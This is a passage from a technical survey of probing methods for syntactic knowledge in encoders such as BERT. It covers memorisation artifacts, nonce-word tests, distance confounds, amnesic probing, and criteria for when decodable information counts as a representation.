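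A probe can sometimes do well on an encoder with random weights, which has learned nothing about language. Zhang and Bowman drew attention to this in 2018. Ray Choudhury and Kalra (2023), in *Implications of Annotation Artifacts in Edge Probing Test Datasets*, argue that the test data are largely to blame, because so many test items also occur in the training data. They counted the items that a probe could solve by exact memorisation in 17 datasets, among them the two treebanks that Liu and colleagues used:

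| Items they count as solvable by memorising | English Web Treebank | Penn Treebank |
|---|---|---|
| Tagging | 89.7% | 97.1% |
| Arc labelling | 38.0% | 62.2% |
| Arc prediction | 42.4% | 68.0% |

The tagging figures are probably too high. Ray Choudhury and Kalra define these items as ones that occur in the training data with only one label. A second count covers the items a probe could get right from how often each item has each label in the training data. Every item in the first count should also be in the second, yet for tagging the Penn Treebank the first count is 97.1% and the second is only 42.0%. The 97.1% may be the share of test words that occur anywhere in the training text. If so, it is an upper limit on what memorising could achieve.

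The figures are upper limits, but they still show that the two treebanks share a cue and that it is stronger in newswire. BERT-base's probes also scored higher on newswire in all three tasks. Some of that advantage may come from repetition, which is more common in newswire partly because its training set has more than four times as many words.

To test whether probes use the cue, Ray Choudhury and Kalra removed the memorisable items from the test sets and measured the relative fall in accuracy. On a task that divides sentences into short phrases, a linear probe's accuracy fell by 12% with BERT and by 25% with an untrained copy. The fall was larger with the untrained encoder on 11 of the 17 datasets, including every dataset for tagging and arc labelling. So probes on untrained encoders rely more on repetition, and the filtered tests separate trained from untrained encoders more clearly than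 the full tests. This is good evidence that pretraining adds something beyond memorised items, though it doesn't show that what it adds is grammar.

In arc prediction, the pattern reversed on both treebanks, with the untrained encoder losing no more than the trained one. Removing repeated items was therefore not enough to distinguish the untrained encoder from the trained one on either treebank. This may be because an untrained encoder still passes on each word's position, which helps in guessing whether two words are connected.

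The filtered test sets are also small and unusual. If the published shares are right, only about 1,600 of the 56,684 newswire tagging items remain, and these are probably mostly rare words and names. A researcher who filters two treebanks should report how many items remain in each and what kinds of words they are.

### Neighbouring words

A probe can use context to identify a word's part of speech even if the encoder doesn't represent parts of speech. In "The Met is closing soon", an example from Ray Choudhury and Kalra, "the" and "is" show that "Met" is a noun. The encoder might store a noun marker in the vector for "Met", or it might store only the identity of the previous word, with the probe learning that nouns follow "the". Either way, the probe would work on newspapers, encyclopedias and chat messages, because "the" precedes nouns in all of them.

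Conditional probing offers a test if the researcher widens the baseline $B$ from the word's own context-free vector to include those of its neighbours, say two on each side. Any remaining gain would have to come from more distant words or from a combination of the neighbours that the probe can't compute by itself. A linear probe can't compute much, so a gain could still mean that the encoder has combined neighbouring words in some simple way. A somewhat larger probe on the baseline would make the test stricter.

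Comparing the probe with a five-word-window baseline on both corpora would be more informative than finding that its accuracies match. If the probe did much better than the baseline on both, neighbouring words couldn't fully explain its accuracy on either.

### Word meaning

A dependency probe could use meaning as a shortcut. Given vectors for "dog", "bone" and "chewed", it could guess the subject and object from what dogs and bones usually do. Hall Maudslay and Cotterell (2021), in *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, tested this with sentences in the style of Lewis Carroll's poem "Jabberwocky". They trained probes on ordinary sentences. For testing, they kept the dependency trees from the test part of the English Web Treebank but replaced words with invented ones that have suitable endings, as in "I povicated your briticists very much".

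They tried two probes on the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa. The first learns to build the tree directly and is scored by the percentage of correct links between words, ignoring direction. Its score fell by 15.4 points on average, although BERT remained 20.4 points ahead of a baseline that combined context-free vectors with word positions. The second was the structural probe, scored by the rank correlation between predicted and true tree distances. They compared it with a baseline that ignores the words and predicts the most common links for a sentence of that length. BERT's lead over this baseline fell by 53%, from 0.078 to 0.037, and RoBERTa's by 77%, from 0.074 to 0.017. GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links every word to the next one.

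Hall Maudslay and Cotterell draw no conclusion about what the encoders represent, because the probes may be responsible for the drop. The invented words were also not in the encoders' training data, and the encoders would have had to process them as strings of fragments, so the drop reflects both the loss of meaning and the unfamiliar input.

*Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks* avoids strange words by using real ones in the wrong places. It replaces each content word with another that occurs elsewhere in the treebank with the same tag, the same relation to its head and the same kinds of dependents. The study trained DepProbe, the linear probe that predicts heads and labels, on the original treebanks and tested it on both versions. It used mBERT and mGPT, a multilingual model that predicts the next word from the preceding ones. The scores are labelled attachment scores (LAS):

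| | mBERT, original | mBERT, drop | mGPT, original | mGPT, drop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 55.5 | 8.3 | 53.4 | 13.5 |
| English | 67.9 | 4.1 | 52.2 | 6.5 |
| French | 70.4 | 4.3 | 64.0 | 6.7 |
| German | 80.2 | 4.0 | 79.9 | 8.1 |
| Russian | 69.2 | 3.1 | 69.6 | 6.0 |

On the altered sentences, the English probe with mBERT kept 94% of its score and the Arabic one 85%. Every probe still scored at least 15.9 points above baselines that used context-free vectors or untrained encoders. Attachment dropped more than labelling in both multilingual models. Some of the drop may come from ungrammatical sentences, since annotators judged only 73% of a German sample and 78% of an English one grammatical.

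These results make it unlikely that word meaning explains most of the score. They are more reassuring than the Jabberwocky results. However, the two studies used different probes and measures, so the sizes of the drops aren't directly comparable.

Replacing the words leaves other cues intact. A noun is always replaced by a word that has been used as a noun in the same kind of position, so that word's usual tag still helps the probe. Words such as "the" and "of" stay in place, and the distance between each word and its head doesn't change. A small drop in accuracy on nonsense sentences is therefore little evidence of whether the probe relies on those cues.

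La Malfa, Wicker and Kwiatkowska (2023), in *Emergent Linguistic Structures in Neural Networks are Fragile*, reach a more pessimistic conclusion from a similar idea. They swapped words for others with the same part of speech in six English UD datasets from different registers and ran four syntactic probing tasks. They found that the probes were brittle and that BERT was no more robust than context-free vectors. But they measured the worst drop that a limited number of swaps could cause, whereas the nonsense treebanks use random replacements. A probe can do well on average and still fail badly on swaps chosen to lower its score. Swapping a word for another with the same part of speech can also change the sentence's syntax tree.

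### Distance and depth

Most words are close to their syntactic heads in any English text. A probe that tends to pick nearby words will therefore find many correct heads in both newswire and web text without detecting any grammatical relation.

In Liu and colleagues' arc prediction experiment, BERT's layer 0 contains each word and its position but nothing about the other words. Probes on it still reached 83.0% on newswire and 80.4% on web text, where guessing gives 50%. That is 85% of the best layer's gain over guessing on newswire and 83% on web text. The results on the two corpora agree closely, but a probe can achieve most of that gain using only pairs of words and their positions. The false arcs led to random words in the sentence, so many were probably longer than the true ones, which makes distance especially useful.

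Diego-Simón and colleagues looked at the same tendency in structural probes on larger models. In "The keys to the cabinet are big", the subject is "keys", but "cabinet" is next to the verb. On sentences with one phrase like "to the cabinet", the probe tended to link the verb to both nouns, and wrong analyses outnumbered right ones. It did worse when both nouns were singular or both were plural, so that either could agree with the verb. This suggests that the probe used some information about number as well as distance.

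Distance and depth are hard to separate in ordinary text, because deeply nested words often belong to long sentences. Diego-Simón and colleagues separated them with invented sentences. In "The mouse that the cat that the fox protects chases moves", the innermost verb is the deepest and also the closest to its subject. Accuracy was higher for inner subject-verb pairs than for outer ones, so distance mattered more than depth. When they held distance constant and varied only depth, accuracy was lowest in the middle of the sentence and higher at both ends. They suspect that the training data cause part of the problem, since many of the arcs in them link neighbouring words. A second treebank would usually have the same imbalance.

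The probes still beat a baseline based on distance by a wide margin, so distance isn't the whole explanation. A researcher comparing corpora can find out how much distance contributes by reporting accuracy separately for each arc length. For arc prediction, every false arc should have the same length as the true arc it is paired with. If results on the two treebanks agree only for short arcs, the claim should be limited to short arcs.

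Control labels can also test whether a probe relies on distance. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), a study of language models' step-by-step reasoning, uses similar controls for a vector's position in the chain of steps. One control gives all vectors at a position the same random label, so a probe can use only position to predict it. Another shuffles the real labels among vectors at the same position, which preserves the relationship between position and label but removes any other link between vectors and labels. All 50 of the study's main probes outperformed the second control. To apply this control to dependencies, a researcher would shuffle the labels among arcs of equal length.

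### Altered labels in Italian

Some researchers defend probing with controls like these. In *Probing Tasks Under Pressure* (Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues, 2021), linear probes predicted 77 properties of a sentence from an Italian BERT's vector for that sentence. The properties included the share of each part of speech, the depth of the syntax tree and the average distance between words and their heads. The data were 21,991 sentences of 10 to 30 words from the Italian UD treebank.

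Miaschi and colleagues then falsified the values, either by swapping the true values between sentences or by drawing random ones from the range found in the treebank. They did each without regard to sentence length, within groups of similar length, and within groups of exactly equal length. For example, a sentence whose words were on average 2.86 words from their heads might be given the value 8.83.

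The probes predicted the true values far better than the false ones. On the true values, the rank correlation between prediction and label averaged 0.66. Miaschi and colleagues report that the score fell by almost 1.0 on the false values, or by about 0.80 when they controlled for length. These figures make sense only as shares of the original score, so the probes lost nearly all of it in the first case and about four fifths in the second. Miaschi and colleagues conclude that probing tasks can be reliable diagnostic methods, and that the probes rely on linguistic knowledge rather than regularities in the dataset.

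The experiment does answer one objection, because it shows that these probes could not fit arbitrary labels and still score well on new sentences. If they could, their success on the true labels would mean nothing.

Swapping values between sentences doesn't answer the objection about shared cues, because it breaks the values' connection with grammar but also with the words, their meanings and everything else in the sentence. A probe that relied entirely on vocabulary would fail on the swapped values, just as a probe that relied on grammar would. The result is expected under both explanations, so, like agreement between two corpora, it doesn't change the odds between them.

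The exception is sentence length, which the restricted versions preserve. On those versions, the probes kept about a fifth of their score, so length alone accounts for part of it. The effect was strongest for properties of the tree, such as depth, which tend to grow with sentence length. *Testing the Effectiveness of the Diagnostic Probing Paradigm on Italian Treebanks* (Miaschi, Alzetta and colleagues, 2023), a later version of the work, describes length as a highly influential factor that can confound the probe's predictions.

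A more direct test would keep the true values and compute the correlation separately among sentences of each length. Length couldn't explain any correlation that remained. A researcher comparing two treebanks could run this test on both, and could test any other suspected cue the same way, by comparing only items that share the same value of that cue.

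## Whether the model uses what the probe finds

Even if a researcher rules out every shortcut, a probe's score describes only the vectors, not what the encoder does with them. "BERT knows parts of speech" can mean at least three things:

- Part of speech is decodable, so a probe can predict it from the vectors.
- The encoder represents part of speech, so something in the vectors stands for it in the encoder's own processing.
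- The encoder's predictions depend on part of speech, so they would change if that information disappeared.

Suppose one number in each vector is 1 for nouns and 0 for all other words, but the next layer multiplies that number by zero. A probe trained on either news or chat messages would identify nouns perfectly in both, yet changing the number would never change the model's predictions. Agreement between corpora is evidence that a property can be decoded, but it is just as likely whether or not the encoder uses the property.

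### Properties that a task doesn't need

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, showed that trained networks can hold information their task doesn't need. The task was to decide whether one sentence follows from another. They trained some sentence encoders only on pairs in which both main verbs were in the past tense, so tense couldn't help with the task. They trained others on the same number of unrestricted pairs, then probed both sets of encoders for tense. They repeated the experiment for the number (singular or plural) of the subject and of the object.

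These are the probe accuracies for one type of encoder, a recurrent network that averages its vectors over the sentence. Guessing gives 50%.

| Property | GloVe start, unrestricted | GloVe start, property constant | Random start, unrestricted | Random start, property constant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense | 82.9 | 82.8 | 63.8 | 63.1 |
| Subject number | 79.5 | 78.8 | 68.5 | 69.1 |
| Object number | 76.1 | 75.5 | 63.9 | 63.8 |

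The probes' scores hardly changed when the property was useless for the task. Much of their accuracy, especially for tense, came from the GloVe word vectors the encoders started with, but the probes stayed above chance without them.

The control data probably included some sentences in other tenses, because the rules for sorting sentences by tense agreed with an existing benchmark's labels only 89% of the time. An artificial task avoids this problem. Ravichander and colleagues trained a network to decide whether two strings begin with the same letter, after inserting the letter *c* at random into half of the strings. A probe could still detect the *c* well above chance. Networks with smaller vectors held less information about the *c* but did the main task equally well, so spare capacity may partly explain why the network encodes it.

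BERT is a different case, because it learns to predict missing words, and part of speech should help with that. These experiments therefore don't show that BERT ignores parts of speech, only that a high probe score isn't enough to tell whether it uses them.

### Removing a property from the vectors

A more direct test is to remove the property and see whether the encoder's predictions get worse. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, did this with BERT-base:

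1. Train a linear probe, with weights $W$, to predict the property from the final layer's vectors.
2. Remove from every vector $h$ the part that the probe reads.
3. Train a new probe on the altered vectors and remove what it reads too, because other directions may carry the same information.
4. Stop when a new probe does no more than one point better than always guessing the most common label.
5. Pass the altered vectors to BERT's word-prediction layer and measure how often it still predicts the right word.

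If the rows of $W$ are linearly independent, step 2 computes

$$h' = h - W^\top (W W^\top)^{-1} W h$$

so that $Wh' = 0$ and the probe gives the same answer for every word. Take a probe that reads the single direction $w = (0.6, 0.8)$ and a word with the vector $(5, 5)$. The probe reads $0.6 \times 5 + 0.8 \times 5 = 7$. Subtracting $7w$ leaves $(0.8, -0.6)$, from which the probe reads 0. Everything at right angles to $w$ stays as it was.

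Removing any direction may do some damage, so Elazar and colleagues also removed the same number of random directions. They ran the test both with the word visible in the input, as in most probing work, and with the word masked, as in BERT's training. The table gives the percentage of words predicted correctly:

| Property | Visible, intact | Visible, random removal | Visible, property removed | Masked, intact | Masked, random removal | Masked, property removed |
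|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 coarse part-of-speech tags | 94.1 | 89.7 | 61.9 | 57.0 | 54.6 | 33.3 |
| 45 fine part-of-speech tags | 94.1 | 56.5 | 12.3 | 57.0 | 24.7 | 6.0 |
| 41 dependency labels | 94.1 | 12.3 | 7.1 | 57.0 | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Phrase beginnings | 94.0 | 93.8 | 94.2 | 57.7 | 57.5 | 56.9 |

The result for coarse tags is convincing. When words were masked, removing the tags lowered BERT's score by 21 points more than random removal did. The new errors are also consistent with BERT using the tags. Without them, it often replaced function words with content words, such as "and" with "rotate". Among 12,700 determiners, conjunctions and punctuation marks, it predicted a noun or verb 200 times before the removal and 3,982 times after.

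The evidence for dependency labels is much weaker. Each round removes as many directions as there are labels, and with visible words the procedure had removed 738 of the 768 directions by the stopping point. With masked words the nominal total was 820, which is more directions than the vectors have, so nothing useful was left in either the test or the control and both scored 4.7%. Elazar and colleagues conclude from the visible-word results that dependency information is important for word prediction, but random removal accounts for 82 of the 87 points lost. The experiment also removed only the label of each word's relation to its head, so it doesn't test whether BERT uses the heads themselves.

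Phrase beginnings are the clearest example of information that a probe can decode but BERT apparently doesn't use. A probe identified them with 85% accuracy, compared with 59% for always guessing the more common answer, yet removing this information slightly improved the prediction of visible words. BERT may have used it in earlier layers. Across all six properties, probe accuracy had almost no correlation with how much damage removal caused, though six points are too few to show much.

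The removed directions may also carry information besides the property. To check this, Elazar and colleagues added the correct label back to the altered vectors and retrained the word-prediction step. For coarse tags, accuracy recovered fully. But with masked words it rose to 66.5%, above the original 57.0%, probably because knowing a hidden word's true tag narrows down the candidates. The recovery is therefore weaker evidence than it seems that the procedure removed only part of speech.

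### Layers that matter and layers that score well

Elazar and colleagues also removed the coarse tags from one layer at a time, let the remaining layers run, and compared the damage with random removal. When the words were visible, probes could read the tags with more than 80% accuracy at every layer, but removal did by far the most harm at layer 11, where performance fell by 41 points. When the words were masked, removal did the most harm at layer 12 and around layer 3, although probes could read the tags accurately only towards the top layers.

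Neither pattern matches the BERT-base curves on newswire and web text, where tagging accuracy peaks at layers 6 and 8. A layer curve can therefore replicate across corpora without showing at which layers the tags affect predictions.

The damage from removing information at one layer is not a simple measure of that layer's importance either, because later layers can rebuild the information. When the words were visible, removing the tags from any of the first seven layers lowered the tagging accuracy of later probes by only 6 to 13 points. Removing the tags early may therefore do little harm even if the encoder needs them, because later layers can recover them.

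### Probe scores and grammatical behaviour

If encoders use the syntax that probes find, encoders with better probe scores might also make better grammatical choices. *Mechanisms vs. Outcomes* tested this on 32 models with up to 8 billion parameters. It used three linear probes: the structural probe, a variant that rotates and rescales the vectors, and one that predicts each word's head. All three were trained on Penn Treebank sentences that an automatic parser had annotated in UD.

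The grammatical test was BLiMP, a benchmark of 67,000 pairs of English sentences, one acceptable and one not. A model passes an item if it gives the acceptable sentence the higher probability. The study then used each probe's score on the acceptable sentences to predict the models' accuracy. The adjusted $R^2$ is the share of the variation between models that the probe explains, corrected for chance, and can fall slightly below zero:

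| Probe | Whole benchmark | Subject-verb agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | 0.049 | 0.007 |
| Rotated and rescaled | 0.035 | 0.014 |
| Head-predicting | −0.033 | 0.041 |

None of these relationships was statistically significant. Only one of the benchmark's 13 phenomena, the agreement of words such as "himself" with what they refer to, gave a significant result, and it did so with two of the probes. Even that result may not reflect syntax, because a control probe that had learned only distances between GloVe vectors also correlated strongly with one of the grammatical tests.

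The study also compared the probe and the model item by item. For agreement, it checked whether the probe had found the arc between subject and verb, and whether the model had chosen the right sentence. The two outcomes matched in only 40% to 60% of cases, about as often as two coin tosses match.

The probes were trained on newswire but scored in a similar range on BLiMP's artificial sentences. Even so, they didn't predict the model's behaviour.

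However, the models may still use syntax despite this result. All 32 could use it to a similar extent and differ in accuracy for other reasons. A modest relationship could also easily have gone undetected in such a small sample. With 32 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.35 to be significant, and the structural probe's result on the whole benchmark corresponds to a correlation of about 0.28.

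### Choosing an encoder with a probe

Probe scores are more useful for predicting how well an encoder will do after further training on the same task. Müller-Eberstein, van der Goot and Plank (2022), in *Sort by Structure*, tested this for dependency parsing with DepProbe, the linear probe that builds labelled trees. For each of 46 combinations of a language model and a UD treebank, in nine languages, they trained DepProbe on frozen vectors and trained a full parser with updates to the encoder's weights allowed.

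Of any two combinations, the one with the higher probe score also had the better parser 79% of the time. This figure appears to include comparisons between languages, such as a Finnish model with a Chinese one, which don't help someone choose an encoder for a single language.

The published scores allow a stricter check within each language. The probe ranked 57% of encoder pairs correctly, leaving out ties, and the encoder it ranked highest produced the best parser in only two of the nine languages. But the parser built on that encoder was on average only 0.6 points (LAS) below the best one available, compared with about two points for a random choice. DepProbe trains in minutes and the full parser takes hours, so using the probe to choose an encoder saves substantial time.

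Most of the failures involve one multilingual model, RemBERT. On the English Web Treebank, RemBERT had a lower probe score than mBERT (41.6 against 64.5), but its fully trained parser was better (92.2 against 90.0). Excluding RemBERT raises the published 79% to 89% and the figure within languages to 72%.

The probe's simplicity doesn't explain the exception. When Müller-Eberstein and colleagues trained the full parser's much larger prediction component on frozen vectors, RemBERT still did worse than mBERT in eight of the nine languages. Its dependency information therefore seems harder to extract before the encoder's weights change. The researchers suspect this is because RemBERT uses separate vectors for reading words and predicting them, which is unusual, but one model isn't enough to test this.

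None of this requires the encoder to use dependency relations in its own predictions. A researcher who needs a good parser can rely on decodability, though fully training the best two or three candidates is safer, especially if one has a new design.

### When a decodable pattern counts as a representation

Machine-learning researchers often call any internal vector a representation. Philosophers of cognitive science usually ask for more, and Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their requirements into tests that use probes. A pattern of vectors represents a property if it meets three criteria:

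- **Information:** the vectors carry information about the property.
- **Use:** the system uses that information to perform its task.
- **Misrepresentation:** the vectors can get the property wrong.

Harding treats these as building blocks for a theory of representation, not as a strict definition. A successful probe is enough to show information. Use requires an intervention $a$ that makes the property harder to read from the vector $h$ while leaving other properties alone. If $g_Z$ is a probe for the property and $g_Y$ a probe for some other property, then

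$$H(g_Z(a(h))) > H(g_Z(h)) \qquad \text{and} \qquad D_{KL}(g_Y(h) \,\|\, g_Y(a(h))) \approx 0$$

where $H$ measures how uncertain the probe's prediction is. The first condition has to hold for every plausible way in which the later layers could read the property, and the second for every other property.

Performance must then get worse "in an expected way". Suppose a model has to continue "the man with the children", and the intervention removes the subject's number. If the model now gives "is" and "are" similar probabilities, it was using number. If it instead gives "was" a high probability, its performance may be worse, but not because it lost the subject's number.

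The criterion of misrepresentation is included because explanations must also cover failures. In Harding's example, BERT wrongly judges "John danced waltzes across the room" to be ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that the model represents "waltzes" as a verb. To test this, the researcher changes the vector so that probes classify "waltzes" as a noun, then checks whether BERT's judgment improves.

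This also bears on an old problem about content. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) notes that any theory of representation must explain how a state can have a definite content when the state can also occur in error. If a pattern occurs for nouns and sometimes for verbs like "danced", it could stand for "noun" and occasionally be wrong, or for "noun or noun-like verb" and never be wrong. Finding the same pattern in more corpora won't decide between these interpretations. The paper suggests considering the state's function in the larger system.

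By Harding's criteria, a tagging probe that does well on both news and web text shows that the vectors carry information about the tags in both. Harding also draws on the philosopher Nicholas Shea, who requires the correlation between state and property to hold for a single reason. A probe that transfers from one dataset to the other is better evidence of that than separately trained probes that each do well, since separate probes may read different directions. Neither result shows whether the model uses this information.

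The second corpus can still help with the other criteria. Harding recommends training several probes to sample the ways later layers might decode a property, and probes trained on two corpora give a more varied sample than probes trained on one. An intervention that disrupts the news probe but not the web probe has probably left usable information behind. Unusual text is also a good source of possible misrepresentations, although some philosophers wouldn't count errors caused only by a change in inputs.

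*Representation in large language models* (Yetman, 2025) gives a slightly different account. A state represents a feature if it carries information about the feature, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the feature, and the state plays a causal role in that behaviour. A map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the printing works as well as about the city, but it doesn't represent the ink, because the behaviour of a traveller using the map has nothing to do with the ink.

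"Robust" means that small changes in circumstances don't disrupt the behaviour. The behaviour has to be the encoder's, so stable probe accuracy across corpora isn't enough to meet the definition. For part of speech, robust behaviour could mean that the encoder predicts words of a suitable kind in both news and web text.

### Repeating an intervention on two corpora

Amnesic probing on two corpora could show whether the encoder depends on the property in both, and whether it uses the same directions. The researcher finds the directions for part of speech separately on each corpus, then removes each set from the vectors of both. Here are invented results for the prediction of masked words:

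| Invented accuracy | News | Web text |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing removed | 57% | 50% |
| Random directions removed | 55% | 48% |
| Directions found on news removed | 35% | 38% |
| Directions found on web text removed | 45% | 30% |

As with transfer, the comparison is within each column. On news, removing the news directions lowers performance by 20 points more than random removal does, and removing the web directions lowers it by 10 points more. On web text, the difference from random removal is 18 points for the web directions and 10 for the news directions. Matching probe scores couldn't have shown that the encoder depends on part-of-speech information in both corpora, or that roughly half of the effect remains when the directions come from the other corpus.

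For a fair comparison, the number of directions removed should be the same for both corpora, because the usual stopping rule may remove more from one than from the other. The number should also be small enough that removing that many random directions does little harm, which rules out the dependency-label procedure as Elazar and colleagues ran it. One could instead merge the labels into a few broad classes or, as Harding suggests, adjust each vector gradually until the probe becomes uncertain, with a penalty for changing other probes' predictions.

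The results should also be broken down by tag. In the masked-word experiment, removing the coarse tags lowered the score by 74 points on conjunctions and 66 on determiners, but only 9 on nouns. A corpus with more function words would therefore show a larger drop even if the encoder treated every tag the same way.

Treebank size matters less here than it does for probing. A researcher needs annotated sentences to find the directions, but can measure the damage to word prediction on as much unannotated news or web text as the comparison requires. A small annotated sample is enough to break the results down by tag and to check whether the model's errors are of the expected kind.
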